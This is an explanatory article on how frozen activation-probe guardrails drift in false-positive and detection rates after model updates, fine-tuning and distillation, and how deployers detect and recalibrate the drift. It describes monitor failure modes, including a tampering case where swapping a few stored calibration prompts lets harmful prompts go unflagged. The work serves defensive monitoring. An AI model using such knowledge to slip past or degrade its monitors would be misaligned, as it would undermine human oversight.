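Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at a score of 2.0 or higher. Of 100 benign messages, one scores 2.1, eight score between 1.5 and 1.9, and the rest score below 1.5. Three harmful messages score 1.8, 3.0 and 4.0. The monitor flags one benign message and two harmful ones. A model update then adds 0.5 to every score. Nine benign messages now reach the threshold, so the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 9%. The monitor also catches the third harmful message. The ranking of the messages hasn't changed, so the AUROC stays the same.

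*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) used artificial scores to compare this kind of shift with a weakening of the signal. A shift lowered accuracy at the fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0% and left the AUROC unchanged. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When the signal weakened relative to the noise, the AUROC changed by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. A developer can tell a shift from a weakened signal by regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same prompts.

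### Sixteen public updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how far real updates move the false-positive rate. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts on open models of up to 9 billion parameters, and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then ran the same probe and threshold on the model's successor. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on a second set of prompts, for 18 settings in total. To reduce the effect of chance, they averaged the results over 1,000 different splits of the benign prompts, using one part of each split to set the threshold and the other to test it.

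The first phase covered seven updates. Six turned a base model, which only continues text, into one trained to follow instructions, and the seventh was a new version of a base model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine settings. The second phase covered nine updates, nearly all between models that already followed instructions. The rate at least doubled in two settings and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC did not move by more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 settings across both phases. The table gives seven of these settings.

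| Update | Phase | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 1 | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 1 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1 | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
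| OLMo 2 7B, base to first instruct stage | 2 | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 2 | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is a little higher than these two figures imply because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions.) On a service with 10 million conversations a day, daily false alarms would rise from about 100,000 to 1.5 million. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, precision would fall from 3.8% to 0.5%, even though the probe would catch twice as many harmful conversations.

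The last row is arguably worse, because detection halved even though false alarms almost disappeared. The people answering the alarms would see fewer of them and could easily mistake the update for an improvement.

Four of the ten settings where the rate at least doubled on average are borderline, because their range across the 1,000 divisions extended below a factor of two. Shire and Kim also chose this way of classifying the settings after seeing the scores. But the larger changes would count as failures under any reasonable cut-off.

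The difference between 8 of 9 and 3 of 9 doesn't show that turning a base model into an assistant disturbs a probe more than later updates do, because the two phases also differed in method. In the first phase, the probes read every prompt as raw text. In the second, the instruction-following models received prompts in the chat format they were trained on, and the probes averaged activations over the user's message only. Most of the first phase also used a different set of prompts, and no written rule determined which updates it included. The results changed when Shire and Kim had the second-phase probes read only the last position of the formatted prompt. No setting's false alarm rate doubled, and two settings newly counted as failures open to missed attacks. That test also used newly chosen layers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reading position. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent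 anonymous study, *The Base Case*, which did find that thresholds moved less when the model had already been through post-training.

### How the mean and spread of benign scores predict the new rate

Shire and Kim explain most of the changes with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Call these μ₀ and σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Their model turns each old benign score x into

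μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the results reach the old threshold T. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the new false-positive rate is simply

P(Z ≥ (T − μ₁)/σ₁)

where Z is a standard normal variable.

Suppose benign scores have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A threshold that flags the top 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at −4 + 2.33 × 1.5, or about −0.51. An update then raises the mean to −3 and the standard deviation to 1.8. The threshold is now only (−0.51 + 3)/1.8, or 1.38, standard deviations above the mean, and 8.3% of benign messages reach it. The higher mean alone would have raised the rate to 4.8%, and the wider spread alone to 2.6%.

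Shire and Kim wrote down their predictions for the second phase before they had any of its evaluation scores. They tested each of the nine updates at several layers, for a total of 63 cases, and their model's prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90.5% of them. A version that accounted only for the shift in the mean was that close in 73%. Many of the cases were easy to predict because they hardly changed. Among the 22 that did change, the full model was close in 77% and the shift-only version in 41%. The model uses the mean and spread of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates, so these results are evidence about why the rate changed, not a forecast.

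The account also suggests that a shift in scores multiplies the false-positive rate most when the threshold is strict. If scores are normally distributed, an upward shift of one standard deviation multiplies a false-positive rate of 5% by about 5, 1% by about 9, and 1 in 100,000 by about 55. Shire and Kim's results are consistent with this, since the rate at least doubled in only five of the 18 settings when the target was 5%, but they tested no target stricter than 1%.

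### Checks to run after an update

A deployer could check for damage by measuring the AUROC again on labelled prompts. Shire and Kim built such a check from criteria that Duan set in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026). Their check raises a warning if the AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70.

Their alternative needs only the benign prompts originally used to set the threshold. The deployer runs them through the new model, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and estimates the false-positive rate by assuming the scores are normally distributed. The check raises a warning if the estimate has at least doubled or at least halved. An even simpler check counts how many of the stored prompts now reach the threshold. A fourth check, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, looks for any difference between the old and new distributions of scores.

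| Check | Damaging changes caught | Harmless changes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Rate estimated from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Any change in the distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

These figures come from 156 combinations of setting and layer in the first phase. The combinations share a handful of models, so they amount to far fewer than 156 independent tests. The update did damage in about two-thirds of the combinations. If only 1 update in 10 did damage, half of the warnings from the estimated rate would be false. That hardly matters here, because a false warning leads only to a closer look at the threshold.

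Comparing a model's activations before and after an update is a poor way to tell whether the false-positive rate has changed. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, a standard measure of similarity, on which 1 means identical up to rotation and scale, was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

A check on typical benign prompts can also miss a change that affects one kind of user. The update from Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini raised the overall false-positive rate by about a fifth, but on XSTest, a set that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the probe flagged 2.2 times as many safe prompts as before.

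### Fine-tuning, compression and distillation

A deployer can also degrade a probe by modifying the model. Duan tested probes for four properties on two open models after *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small additional matrices. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of tests after quantisation, 43% after LoRA and 54% when LoRA was applied to a quantised model. Drops that large were most common for personal data probes, occurring in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes trained to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

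Duan didn't measure the false-positive rate at the old threshold, so these results may understate the problem. Shire and Kim did measure it when they fine-tuned Mistral 7B. The rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target after 25 training steps on general instructions, and 21 times the target after 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for making models safer. On average, the safety training moved benign prompts towards the side of the probe that indicates harm. They did only one training run on each dataset, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a developer shouldn't assume that an update meant to improve safety will leave the monitor's false-positive rate unchanged.

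Compression can instead lower the rate. Shire and Kim cite another concurrent study, *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression*, in which a probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after the researchers removed some of the model's weights.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes from four base models to versions of those models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011, and Tsatsos concludes that developers can reuse such probes. At their default threshold, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts from another collection on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled versions. Tsatsos did not choose that threshold to achieve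 a particular false-positive rate, and advises recalibrating it on each new dataset.

Another approach makes the probe depend less on one model's activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each message by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred fixed example prompts. These angles stay the same if an update rotates all the activations together. Probes that used the angles kept more of their AUROC after quantisation and fine-tuning than ordinary probes did. The comparison is in AUROC, so a deployer would still have to check the threshold.

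### Re-setting the threshold

If the ranking is still intact after the update, the deployer can reset the threshold by scoring the stored benign prompts with the new model and picking the value that 1% of them reach. This requires no new labels or retraining of the probe. In the nine first-phase settings, it brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

Setting a new threshold doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. For the update with the largest rise, detection was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% with the outdated threshold and 35.1% with the new one. Most of the apparent gain had come from flagging far more of everything. With the new threshold, detection was close to or above its old level in all other settings except the same update on the second set of prompts.

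Duan instead learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones by running unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model. By Duan's AUROC-based standard, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Shire and Kim tried two variants of the idea on 27 cases. The false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one variant and in 13 with the other. A deployer who realigns the activations still has to measure the false-positive rate at the threshold.

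To re-set the threshold, the deployer must have kept the text of benign prompts, because scores from the old model can't show how the new one will respond. The prompts must also resemble current benign traffic, since a probe can flag one kind of harmless request far more often than another even when the model stays the same. *The Base Case* found that re-setting a threshold restored the intended false alarm rate only when the benign prompts came from the population the developer had originally used.

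A deployer could reset the threshold using fresh prompts from live traffic. They would work out what share of recent traffic reached the old threshold, then choose a new threshold that the same share reaches. The new threshold will be too strict if harmful requests become more common in the meantime. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probe missed at least two-thirds of harmful prompts.

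The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of the 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones chosen to do the most damage, the reset threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Even without tampering, benign prompts can't reveal a loss of detection. Shire and Kim therefore also kept a few dozen labelled harmful prompts for each of three kinds of harm, which exposed losses that the other checks had missed.

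### Recalibration as part of a release

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a way to keep a threshold's false alarm rate stable across updates. Berlin works at Cisco AI Defense, where the detectors look for security threats and need frequent retraining. At each release, the method scores a large set of benign examples and converts the detector's raw scores to a fixed scale. On that scale, 1% of benign examples score 0.3 or higher, 0.1% score 0.5 or higher, and 0.01% score 0.7 or higher. A customer who blocks everything above 0.7 can keep that setting when the detector changes.

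Berlin tested the method on a single credit card fraud detector, not on probes or across a series of releases. On transactions not used for calibration, the false-positive rate was within 2.3% of its target for targets from 10% down to 0.1%. At a target of 0.01%, it was about 7% off, but only 13 of 139,315 benign transactions exceeded the threshold, so the true rate could be anywhere from half the target to 1.6 times it.

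As with the panel of features, the number of benign examples limits how precisely a developer can set the threshold. By Berlin's estimates, measuring a 1% rate to within a tenth of its value, with roughly 95% confidence, takes 40,000 benign examples, and measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 even to within half its value takes 1.6 million. With 1,000 prompts, as in Shire and Kim's repair, a single measurement of a 1% rate could be off by about 63% of its value. Shire and Kim's repaired rates were so close to the target because they were averages over many divisions of the data. A deployer resets the threshold only once, so they would need a stricter rule, like the one for certifying an agent's alarm, to be confident of staying below the limit.

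Other developers leave recalibration to their customers. OpenAI warns users of its moderation service, which scores text and images for harmful content, that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that rules based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". The service is a content classifier rather than an activation probe, but customers who use a fixed cut-off have the same problem. A customer that has kept a set of its own harmless messages can rescore them after each upgrade and adjust the cut-off to restore the earlier false alarm rate.
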